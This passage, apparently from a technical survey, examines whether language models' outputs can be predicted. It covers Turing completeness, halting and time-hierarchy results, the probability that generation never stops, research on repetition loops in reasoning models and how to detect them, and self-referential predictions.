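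Li and Wang use a Post machine, a simple computer whose only memory is a queue, to show that the model can do whatever the Turing machine does. At each step, the Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. It can simulate a Turing machine by cycling the contents of the tape through the queue. A sliding window is also a queue, since the oldest token leaves as a new one arrives. Each token in the model's vocabulary stands for a symbol and the Post machine's current state, so each new token records one step of the machine.

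Earlier proofs required a window as long as the whole computation. Li and Wang's proof requires one only as large as the computation's memory, which can be far smaller. For example, a program that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, can run in a modest amount of memory, though researchers widely believe it may need an enormous number of steps.

The construction is slow because simulating each step of a Turing machine that uses s(n) cells of memory takes on the order of s(n) tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), by the same two researchers, reduces this to about s(n)^c tokens per step, where c can be any positive number, however small, if the network has enough layers and attention heads. Attention heads are the components that draw information from earlier tokens.

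These theorems show that halting is decidable for a model with a fixed window, which amounts to a fixed memory, and undecidable only if the window has no limit. Because they are about networks whose parameters someone could choose by hand, they don't show that a trained chat model can follow a long program without mistakes.

### One fixed system or a growing family

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that results like this one should not count as proofs of Turing completeness. A Turing machine is a single device that handles inputs of any length, but a proof that enlarges the window or the precision for longer inputs describes a family of different models. Cui and colleagues compare this family to a series of electronic circuits, each built for one input length, none of which can handle every length. They count Li and Wang's 2025 theorem among these proofs because its window grows.

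Companies deploy something closer to what Cui and colleagues call a fixed system, which combines one trained network, one rule for choosing tokens and one context manager. The context manager is the software that decides what text the network sees when the full text doesn't fit in the context window. Cui and colleagues show that the choice of context manager matters a great deal.

If the model replaces older text with a summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory. It cannot, for example, reliably check whether two passages of arbitrary length are identical. Another method keeps the whole text in a queue. The network reads a few tokens at the front and generates a new one, then the software removes the first token and adds the new one to the back. Unlike the sliding window described above, this method keeps text outside the window so the network can read it later. The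 queue never grows beyond the length of the input, so the memory is proportional to that length. A window of two tokens is then enough to match any Turing machine with the same amount of memory.

The following table applies the cycle argument to these cases, assuming a deterministic system and, except in the first row, no limit on length.

| When the text outgrows the window | Working memory | Is halting decidable? |
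|---|---|---|
| the software ends the reply | the window | yes, every reply stops |
| the model summarises older text | constant | yes |
| the rest of the text waits in a queue | proportional to the input | yes |
| the model reads and writes an unlimited external store | unlimited | no |

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, also find limits on what a single fixed network can compute. They prove that a transformer with finite precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. As the text grows, rounding makes the numbers encoding position repeat, and some of the weights the network gives to earlier tokens shrink to zero. But they can build a system that imitates any given Turing machine by running the network in a loop and adding a memory with simple tools for reading and editing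 it. Each turn of the loop carries out one step of the machine.

They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operations. The models either answered in a single reply or worked through the expression one operation at a time, with the current expression stored in external memory. At 30 operations, the step-by-step method was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, or was worse, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. The experiment shows that external memory makes long calculations more reliable, but no finite test could establish unlimited computing power.

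### When tools bring back the unlimited case

External storage makes halting undecidable if the store can grow without limit and the system can read from it, write to it, and run for any number of steps. A tool that runs code can also make halting undecidable. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can execute Python programs, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of what the network can do.

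In a system of this kind, a reply may end promptly with a request for a tool, and the task then continues in the next reply. We can therefore be certain that every reply will stop and still have no general method for telling whether the whole task will.

Real storage is finite too, but a one-terabyte disk can be in 2 to the power of eight trillion different states, so waiting for a state to repeat is useless. Ordinary computers also have finite storage, and programmers still treat halting as undecidable in general. In practice, the amount of computation needed limits prediction for both a plain model and one with tools.

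### Why no general predictor is much faster than running the program

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a program stops on a given input within T steps. It is decidable, because we can run the program for T steps and check whether it has stopped. We can adapt the halting proof to find out whether a cleverer method could be much faster.

Suppose a predictor H answers this question correctly for every program in at most T/2 steps, where T is some easily computed function of the input's length, such as its cube. As before, the contrary program D takes a program p, uses H to predict what p does when given its own text, and then does the opposite. This time D keeps running past step T if H returns "yes", and stops at once if H returns "no".

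When D runs on its own text, H uses half of the available time and D needs only a few more steps to act on the result, so H is wrong whichever answer it returns. We can add useless lines to D until T is large enough to leave room for those steps. The same argument works with 0.99T in place of T/2, so a predictor that is right about every program must sometimes take almost as long as the program itself.

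Gao (2016), in *CSE200 Lecture Notes*, uses the same kind of contradiction to prove a weak version of the time hierarchy theorem. The stronger version in Rao (2024), *Lecture 5*, states that if r(n) log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n), then Turing machines can solve some yes-or-no problem in about t(n) steps but not in about r(n) steps. (Both functions must be reasonably easy to compute, and "about" allows for a constant factor.) For example, some problems take more than n² steps but no more than n³. The logarithm appears because a general-purpose machine takes roughly T log T steps to simulate T steps of another machine. Running a program is therefore close to the best general way to predict what it will do.

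The time required looks even worse relative to the length of the question. When T is one billion, it takes only ten digits to write, but running a program for that long takes a billion steps. Gao's notes link this version of the problem to the hierarchy theorem, which implies that no method can answer all such questions in a time that grows only as a power of their length. Such a method would also quickly solve problems that the theorem proves can't be solved quickly.

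These results are about the number of steps, so someone with a faster computer can still finish first by running a copy of the program. They also concern the worst case. A predictor that handles only one kind of program, or that sometimes gives no answer, can be much quicker.

### Foreseeing a long chain of thought

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove a similar theorem for language models that write out their reasoning. They define CoT(r(n)) as the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with about r(n) tokens of reasoning on inputs of length n. For any well-behaved r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero,

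CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)),

where ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and something more. So there are problems that a model can solve with n³ tokens of reasoning but that no model can solve with n². The same holds for n^2.01 and n².

This limits self-prediction. If a model solves one of these problems with n³ tokens and gives its answer in the last token, predicting that token means solving the problem. So no transformer, including this model, can predict the answer correctly on every input using only about n² tokens.

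Le and colleagues could not easily build a contrary program, because one transformer has no natural way to read another's parameters and run it. Instead, they used known translations between transformers and Turing machines to get a crude version of the ordinary hierarchy theorem, which separates t(n) tokens from t(n)⁹. They then narrowed the gap by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. Their models use a longer window and more precise arithmetic for longer inputs, so the theorem is about what Cui and colleagues would call a growing family.

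The theorem requires at least n tokens of reasoning, so it does not cover a forecast that a model makes in a single forward pass, without a chain of thought. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A chain of thought takes transformers into classes that researchers believe are much larger.

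A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times one result can build on another. A network with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of computation in one pass. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs 320,000 rounds, and later rounds can depend on tokens written much earlier. If a problem requires thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, a single pass at the start cannot be expected to give the answer.

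But many chains of thought are longer than necessary. A model may write out steps it did not need or use a slow method when a quicker one exists, so a long chain does not prove that its conclusion was hard to predict.

### Tasks with and without a shortcut

Suppose a model follows an instruction to count from 1 to 300, with commas between the numbers. If every number and every comma is one token, the reply will have 300 + 299 = 599 tokens. Anyone can also work out any token without the ones before it. Token 401, for example, is the number 201. Counting to 300 million would take about a million times as many forward passes, but predicting the reply would take hardly any more work.

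Now suppose the instruction is to start from some number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches numbers as high as 9,232. No known formula gives the number of steps for an arbitrary starting number, so in general finding the length of the reply requires doing the calculation. But the last number in the reply is easy to predict, because the process stops only when it reaches 1.

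The two tasks are about equally easy to carry out, but we can predict the length of the output without doing the work only for the first. We know of no such shortcut for the second, though one may exist. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems have no shortcut, but the problems in its proof are artificial, and it does not establish whether a particular task given to a chatbot has one.

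### The cost of an exact probability

Under sampling, the best forecast of a property is its probability, such as the chance that a reply will contain a refusal. By definition, this is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that have the property:

P(property) = Σ p(y), where the sum runs over every reply y with the property.

A language model computes the probabilities of the next token in one forward pass, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of calculating the probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". Doing this directly requires considering every sequence of tokens that could come before that word. If each token were independent of the others, a single lookup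 would be enough, but such a model would write very poor text.

We could use a shortcut to calculate the toy model's probability of producing "good". Let g be the probability that the reply will contain "good", given that the text so far is "very". The next token is "good" with probability 0.6 and "very" with probability 0.3, and after another "very" the probability is again g. So g = 0.6 + 0.3g, which gives g = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. From the start of the reply, the probability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.83, as in the first section.

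This works because the toy model's next token depends only on the last one, so we can treat all texts that end in "very" alike. In a real model, the probabilities can depend on the whole text, so two texts with the same ending generally need separate treatment. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) makes this point and notes that computing such probabilities is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

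The probability of a model's final answer can be hard to calculate even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. For example, a hypothetical model could write 100 random zeros and ones, check them against a list of logical conditions in the prompt, and then write "yes" if they satisfy all the conditions and "no" otherwise. The probability of "yes" is the number of satisfying combinations divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so anyone who could calculate it exactly could tell whether the conditions have a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

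*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between easily computed next-token probabilities and hard problems about whole replies. One such problem is finding the most probable reply, which greedy decoding can miss.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Approximate probabilities are often much cheaper. We can run the model N times on the same prompt and use the fraction of replies with the property as an estimate. If the true probability is p and the runs are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the estimate's error, is

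√(p(1 − p)/N).

| True probability | Standard error, 10 runs | Standard error, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The standard error of the estimate does not depend on the number of possible replies. A thousand runs are enough to estimate a probability of one half to within a few percentage points, even if there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways for the reply to begin. Making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

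Sampling works badly for rare properties. If a property has a true probability of 0.001, the standard error for 1,000 runs is about as large as the probability, and there is a 37% chance that none of the runs will show the property. If just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in the previous example satisfies the conditions, no realistic number of runs will find it.

Importance sampling can sometimes give a more precise estimate from the same amount of computation. It deliberately draws more of the replies that matter to the question, then weights each one to correct for this. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* reports experiments in which it cut the variance, the square of the standard error, to about a sixth of that of plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about six times as many model runs to match that.

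Repeated sampling is the natural baseline for any other method of forecasting a property of a reply. It needs no training or access to hidden states, so anyone who can run the model can use it. A model's stated forecast or a probe is useful if it achieves similar accuracy with less computation. Under greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, a single run is enough, but the forecast then takes as much computation as the reply.

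### Forecasting from one finished run

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) try to avoid the computation that repeated runs require. They train a forecaster to read a single finished run of a reasoning model and estimate how often the model would give the same final answer if it were run again.

The training data came from running the model ten times on each prompt. The target forecast for a run is the fraction of the other usable runs that reached the same answer. If all ten runs are usable and seven give the answer 12, the target forecast for each of those seven is 6/9, or about 0.67. Two runs agree if their final answers match, even if their reasoning is worded differently. The prompts came from three collections covering math word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles.

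Levy and colleagues build the forecaster by copying the reasoning model, adding a component that outputs a single number, and training the whole copy. The forecaster processes the prompt, the reasoning and the answer in one forward pass, whereas each new run of the original model can take thousands. Most of the computation happens beforehand, since ten runs for each of the 4,500 prompts in the data set required at least 45,000 runs.

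Levy and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the runs in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model, the forecaster scored 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, scored 0.22 and 0.27, although by the researchers' estimate they used more than 10,000 times as much computation. The probability that Qwen3.5-2B assigned to its own final answer also predicted poorly, scoring 0.21. One likely reason is that the answer is nearly settled by the time a model finishes its reasoning, so the model can assign it a high probability even if a fresh attempt would produce a different answer.

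Rank correlation measures only the order of the forecasts, so these scores do not show whether an answer with a forecast of 0.7 recurs 70% of the time. The targets are also noisy, because each is estimated from at most nine other runs. The forecaster did not transfer well to new kinds of problem either. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the collections and tested it on the third, using the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think, it scored between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on the third collection raised this to between 0.19 and 0.54.

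The forecaster also starts only after the model has written a full chain of thought and an answer, and it predicts what other runs would do. Levy and colleagues tested how much this matters by training versions that received less of the run. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the full version scored 0.57, a version given the prompt and answer without the reasoning scored 0.32, and a version given only the prompt scored 0.35. Only the prompt-only version could make its forecast before the first token, and its score suggests that the prompt alone gives some indication of how consistent the model's answers will be.

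## The chance that a model never stops

A deterministic model with finite memory either stops or repeats itself forever. A model that samples its tokens can break out of a cycle at any repetition, so the question is how likely it is to stop.

Let p_t be the probability that the model emits the end token at step t, given that it has not stopped earlier. The model gets past step t with probability 1 − p_t, so

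P(never stops) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

In a real model, the end token's probability depends on the text so far, so p_t is the average of that probability over all the unfinished texts the model could have written by step t, weighted by how likely each text is.

### Three cases

Suppose first that p_t is always 0.1. The chance of getting past n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the model is certain to stop. It takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average.

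Now suppose that p_t = 1/(t + 1), so the model becomes less and less likely to stop as it writes. The chance of getting past n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of reaching step n is now 1/n, which also shrinks to zero, so the model still stops with probability 1. But its expected length is infinite, because it equals the sum of the chances of reaching each step, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Half of all replies end at the first step, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the average infinite.

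Finally, suppose that p_t = 1/(t + 1)². Each factor 1 − p_t equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and most of the terms cancel when we multiply the factors. The chance of getting past n steps is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as n grows, so half of all replies never end.

| p_t | Past 10 steps | Past 100 steps | Past 1,000 steps | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 |
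| 1/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |

If the chance of stopping at step t is p_t = 1/(t + 1)², almost every reply that ends does so early. A reply has a 0.5 chance of running forever and about a 0.505 chance of passing 100 steps, so one that has passed 100 steps has a 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, chance of running forever.

### When stopping is certain

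A language model is tight if it stops with probability 1. Let p_t be the probability that the model stops at step t, given that it has not stopped earlier. The model is tight if and only if p_t equals 1 at some step or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give this condition in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* and credit it to earlier work by Clara Meister and colleagues.

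Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of getting past n steps is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_n)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the terms after some step add up to less than 1. Once a model gets past that step, its chance of ever stopping is at most that total, so it may run forever. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.64.

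A model may never stop even if the end token has a positive probability at every step. Du and colleagues describe a tiny network that gives the end token a probability of 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, starting from t = 0. This probability falls so quickly that the output ends only about 70% of the time. A model can also be tight, meaning that it stops with probability 1, even if it can't stop at every step. For example, a model that can stop only at every second step, with probability 0.1 each time, is tight.

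### Transformers are tight

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, provided that the software samples from the model's full set of probabilities. The main step is to show that the hidden states stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes:

1. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers for the token plus a list for its position. The vocabulary is finite and the position numbers lie between −1 and 1, so these inputs have a maximum size.
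2. The attention step in each layer takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The weights sum to 1, so the average cannot be larger than the largest item in it.
3. The other operations in a layer are continuous functions that act on one token's list at a time. Such functions turn inputs of limited size into outputs of limited size.
4. The number of layers is fixed, so the final hidden states, and the scores that the network computes from them, also have a maximum size.

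Because the scores are bounded, the end token's probability is at least some fixed ε > 0 for any text. The chance of getting past n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The argument is shorter for a model whose next-token probabilities depend only on the text in a fixed window. The window has finitely many possible contents, each gives the end token a positive probability, and ε is the smallest of these probabilities.

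The proof does not cover networks that replace the usual probability formula with one that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. On a real computer, rounding can also reduce the end token's probability to zero if it is small enough.

The theorem's guarantees about length are also weak, because ε can be extremely small. If a model has 100,000 tokens and the end token's score can fall 50 below all the others, ε is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. The theorem then guarantees only that the average reply is shorter than about 5 × 10²⁶ tokens. Even if ε were as large as 10⁻¹², the guaranteed chance of stopping within 128,000 tokens would be about one in eight million. In practice, the same model might write replies of 300 tokens, because ε is the chance of stopping after the text where the model is least likely to stop, and most replies never reach text like that.

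### An undecidable case

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single list of numbers after each one. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such network, whether it is tight, meaning that it stops with probability 1.

They reduce the halting problem to this question. For any Turing machine M, they build a network whose vocabulary is one letter and the end token. The network carries out one step of M for each letter it writes, using a construction that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in 1995. While M is running, the end token's probability falls rapidly, from 0.12 to 0.018 to 0.0025 and so on. If M never halts, the probability keeps falling, and the total chance of stopping is below 15%. If M halts, the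 end token's score starts to climb, and its probability approaches 1. The network is therefore tight exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always recognise tightness would solve the halting problem.

Chen and colleagues also show that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most probable output, even for tight networks.

Both results assume that the network does exact arithmetic with fractions and that its hidden numbers can grow without limit. If the hidden numbers have a maximum size, the argument for transformers applies and the network is tight. If they also have a fixed number of digits, the network has finitely many states. Du and colleagues give a simple test for finite-state models, which are tight if and only if they can still reach the end token from every state they can enter. The undecidability result therefore applies to idealised recurrent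 networks and gives no reason to doubt that a transformer will stop.

### When the software discards the end token

The guarantee for transformers can fail when the software does not consider every token, as in greedy decoding. Top-k and nucleus sampling also discard tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a set threshold. If the end token is never among the tokens kept, the model cannot stop.

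Du and colleagues give an example with two letters. The model starts with "a". After an "a", it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, a "b" with probability 0.2 and the end token with probability 0.1. After a "b", it writes another "b" with probability 0.9 and the end token with probability 0.1. Under full sampling, the model is tight and its output averages ten letters. Under greedy decoding, it writes "a" forever. If it samples from only the top two tokens at each step, it stops, because it eventually writes a "b", and the end token is one of the top two after a "b".

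*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that keeping more tokens does not always ensure that the output ends. It constructs a recurrent network that stops with probability 1 when sampling from all tokens, but always ranks the end token last. Discarding even the single least probable token at each step therefore removes the end token, so the output never ends.

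That network is artificial, so Welleck and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia, gave them ten-token openings to continue, and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Under greedy decoding, 12% of continuations from a simple recurrent network reached that limit, as did 1.5% from an LSTM, a more elaborate type. Under full sampling, none did. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2, the rates were 0.06% for the simple network and 0.13% for the LSTM.

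They also fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 38% of its continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. This figure is not comparable with those for the recurrent networks, which had a limit of 1,500 tokens, and some of the continuations might have ended a little later. Du and colleagues' theorem implies that GPT-2 is tight under full sampling, so any continuation that would never have ended must be due to greedy decoding.

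Welleck and colleagues propose two remedies. The first keeps the end token among the candidates at every step, which restores the guarantee that generation stops under top-k and nucleus sampling. The second changes the network so that the end token's probability can only rise as the text grows. After t steps, that probability is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, where the designer chooses ε. Once it passes one half, greedy decoding must pick the end token. With ε = 0.0025, the value they used for GPT-2, generation therefore stops within about 280 tokens.

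No continuation from the modified GPT-2 reached the limit, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. One likely reason is that the end token's probability has to rise even when the text is far from finished.

### Repetition in reasoning models

Runaway output often consists of repetition. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found loops in 89% of 4,007 failed attempts by reasoning models to write long reviews of stories. The operator's limit ends such a run, but the user may get nothing from it. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts a run as having no answer if it reaches 32,000 tokens without finishing its reasoning.

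*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) applies the product formula to loops by counting repetitions instead of tokens. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and has room for 3,000 more repetitions before its token limit. If its chance of escaping is 0.001 at each repetition, the loop lasts until the limit with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the chance is 0.00001, that probability is about 97%. The model is tight in both cases, even though it will very likely reach the limit in the second.

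Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often nine open reasoning models loop on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A reply counted as a loop if any 30-gram (a run of 30 pieces of text) appeared at least 20 times.

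| Model | Replies that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The number before "B" in most of these names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models in the same family looped less. The OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that these smaller "student" models were trained on text written by the larger "teacher". The students looped far more than their teacher. If they had learned its probabilities perfectly, they would have looped equally often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

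Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems because they solved more of them, and they often got stuck after finding the answer, repeatedly generating statements that they were about to present it.

These percentages depend on the definition of a loop. When Pipis and colleagues required only ten appearances of a 10-gram, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same formula. When they required 60 appearances of a 30-gram, the looping rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 37% to 22%.

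### What raising the temperature does

Looping became less common in all nine models as the temperature rose. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar effect in failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, though it defined a loop differently, as repeatedly returning to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong. For a 1.5B model, 83% of failures contained such loops under greedy decoding and 48% under nucleus sampling. For a 7B model, the figures were 52% and 38%.

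Pipis and colleagues argue that a higher temperature hides the underlying flaw without fixing it. Suppose a teacher model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. If the student model has not learned to distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the problem is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. With greedy decoding, the student then restates the problem every time, even though the teacher usually moves on.

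They reproduced this by training a small transformer to find paths through networks of points. The correct first turn was hard to learn, and the training examples sometimes returned to the start. In a version whose examples also explored wrong turns, randomness at temperature 1 got the model out of its loops, but it still needed 67 steps on average, whereas a perfect learner would have needed 25.

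One of their real examples supports this explanation. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a probability problem, repeating that each word consisted of two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it five times under greedy decoding. Only the student looped, and it did so all five times. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to label those that contained a useful insight, which it did for 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

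### Two kinds of loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. Its 700 problems include square roots to up to 500 digits, long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, and the prompts tell the model not to skip any steps. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which the model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

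| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it (no reasoning training) | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with thinking) | 4% | 0.3% |

LoopBench causes loops much more often than ordinary problems do. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 7% of AIME 2025. Numerical loops occurred in all types of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models.

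Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures may partly explain the disagreement about size. In both Qwen families, statement loops become less common as the models get larger, but numerical loops do not, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common, so combining the two hides the decline in statement loops. The AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues were probably measuring mostly statement loops.

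The two kinds of loop also start differently. A numerical loop tends to begin when a long calculation fills the recent text with repeated digits, such as a string of zeros. A statement loop tends to begin when the model can't solve the problem but keeps working on it. The model starts one sentence after another with words like "But" and "Wait", and its attention to earlier uses of those words rises sharply.

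Either kind of loop reinforces itself once it begins. The network gives most of its attention to the start of the text and the most recent tokens, which are now copies of one another. The probability of the next repeated token approaches 1, and the hidden states in successive repetitions become almost identical. The chance of escape shrinks with each repetition, much as p_t in the product formula does when stopping is slow or uncertain.

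Counts of exact repetition miss some cases where a model fails to stop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that suppressing word-for-word loops in larger models often led to endless self-correction instead. One model spent thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of a television episode, and continued even after writing "I am looping".

### Detecting a loop before the text repeats

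Duan and colleagues found that the meaning of a model's sentences often starts going round in circles before the wording does. They used this to build a warning system for statement loops. After each sentence i, it averages the hidden states in the last layer and uses a linear probe to turn the average into a score, x_i, that is higher when the states resemble those inside a loop. It then updates a running total:

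S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r),

where r is the average score in runs without loops. A single high score has little effect, but a series of them pushes the total up. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Duan and colleagues tested it on eight reasoning models under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal runs for each. It caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, depending on the model. On average, the alarm came 37 to 51 sentences early, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal runs. When the total didn't have to stay high for several sentences, the system caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal runs.

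The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the model is about to get stuck in a loop. But the forecast comes partway through the reasoning, when the model may already be repeating itself, so it is much easier than predicting a loop from the prompt. The main results also do not show whether the hidden states are needed for the forecast, since a program that counted words like "Wait" might do just as well.

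The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where loops are rarer than in the test. For Phi-4-reasoning, the system caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms in 28% of normal runs. If 50 runs in every 1,000 looped, it would catch 37 of them and raise 266 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

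## When the prediction is part of the output

A probe can read a model's hidden states without changing the reply. But if the model writes a forecast at the start of its reply, the network uses that forecast in computing every later token, so the forecast can change the outcome. Similarly, hearing a prediction of what you are about to do can change what you do.

### Correct predictions as fixed points

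Let x be a prediction and f(x) the outcome once the model has made that prediction. The prediction is correct if f(x) = x, in which case x is called a fixed point of f. f may have one fixed point, several or none.

Suppose a reply must have the form "This answer has ___ words", with a number in the gap. Any one-word number makes the reply five words long, so "five" is the only correct one. The model can write "This answer has five words" without working out anything else about its reply, as long as it then stops.

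Replacing "words" with "letters" removes the fixed point. The rest of the sentence has 20 letters, so "twenty-nine" brings the total to 30, "thirty" brings it to 26, and "twenty-six" brings it back to 29. No number spelled out in English makes the sentence true, but with digits, "This answer has 20 letters" is true. So whether a reply can correctly state its own length may depend on how it writes the number.

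Suppose a user writes, "Predict your answer. Answer yes if you predict no, otherwise answer no." Here f(yes) = no and f(no) = yes, so there is no fixed point. The model can follow the instruction by predicting "no" and answering "yes", or predict correctly by disobeying, but it cannot do both. The program in the halting proof defeats its predictor in the same way. Here too, an outside observer can still predict the answer under greedy decoding.

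If the instruction is "Predict which colour you will name, then name it", every colour is a fixed point, because the model can predict any colour and then name it. Unlike an observer, the model doesn't have to find out beforehand which colour it will pick.

### A program can describe its own output

The yes/no case might suggest that self-reference always causes trouble. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, now called the recursion theorem, shows that it does not. Take any computable procedure Q that receives the text of a program and an input. The theorem guarantees a program e that, on every input x, does what Q does when it receives e's own text:

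e(x) = Q(e, x).

Programmers can therefore write a program as if it had a copy of its own text. The usual method is to include a piece of text both as an instruction and as a quotation, as in this English version:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction, including the quotation. A program that prints its own text in this way is called a quine.

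We can use the theorem to build a program that correctly predicts its own output. Let Q print the program text it receives, followed by a sentence giving the total number of characters in the output. If the resulting program is 500 characters long, its output ends with "This output has 531 characters." That sentence has 31 characters, so the total is correct. The program calculates this total by adding 31 to the length of its own text, which it can do before it prints anything.

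The program finds the number by using a shortcut. If it instead simulated itself from the start, the simulated copy would begin simulating another copy, which would do the same, and none of them would ever finish.

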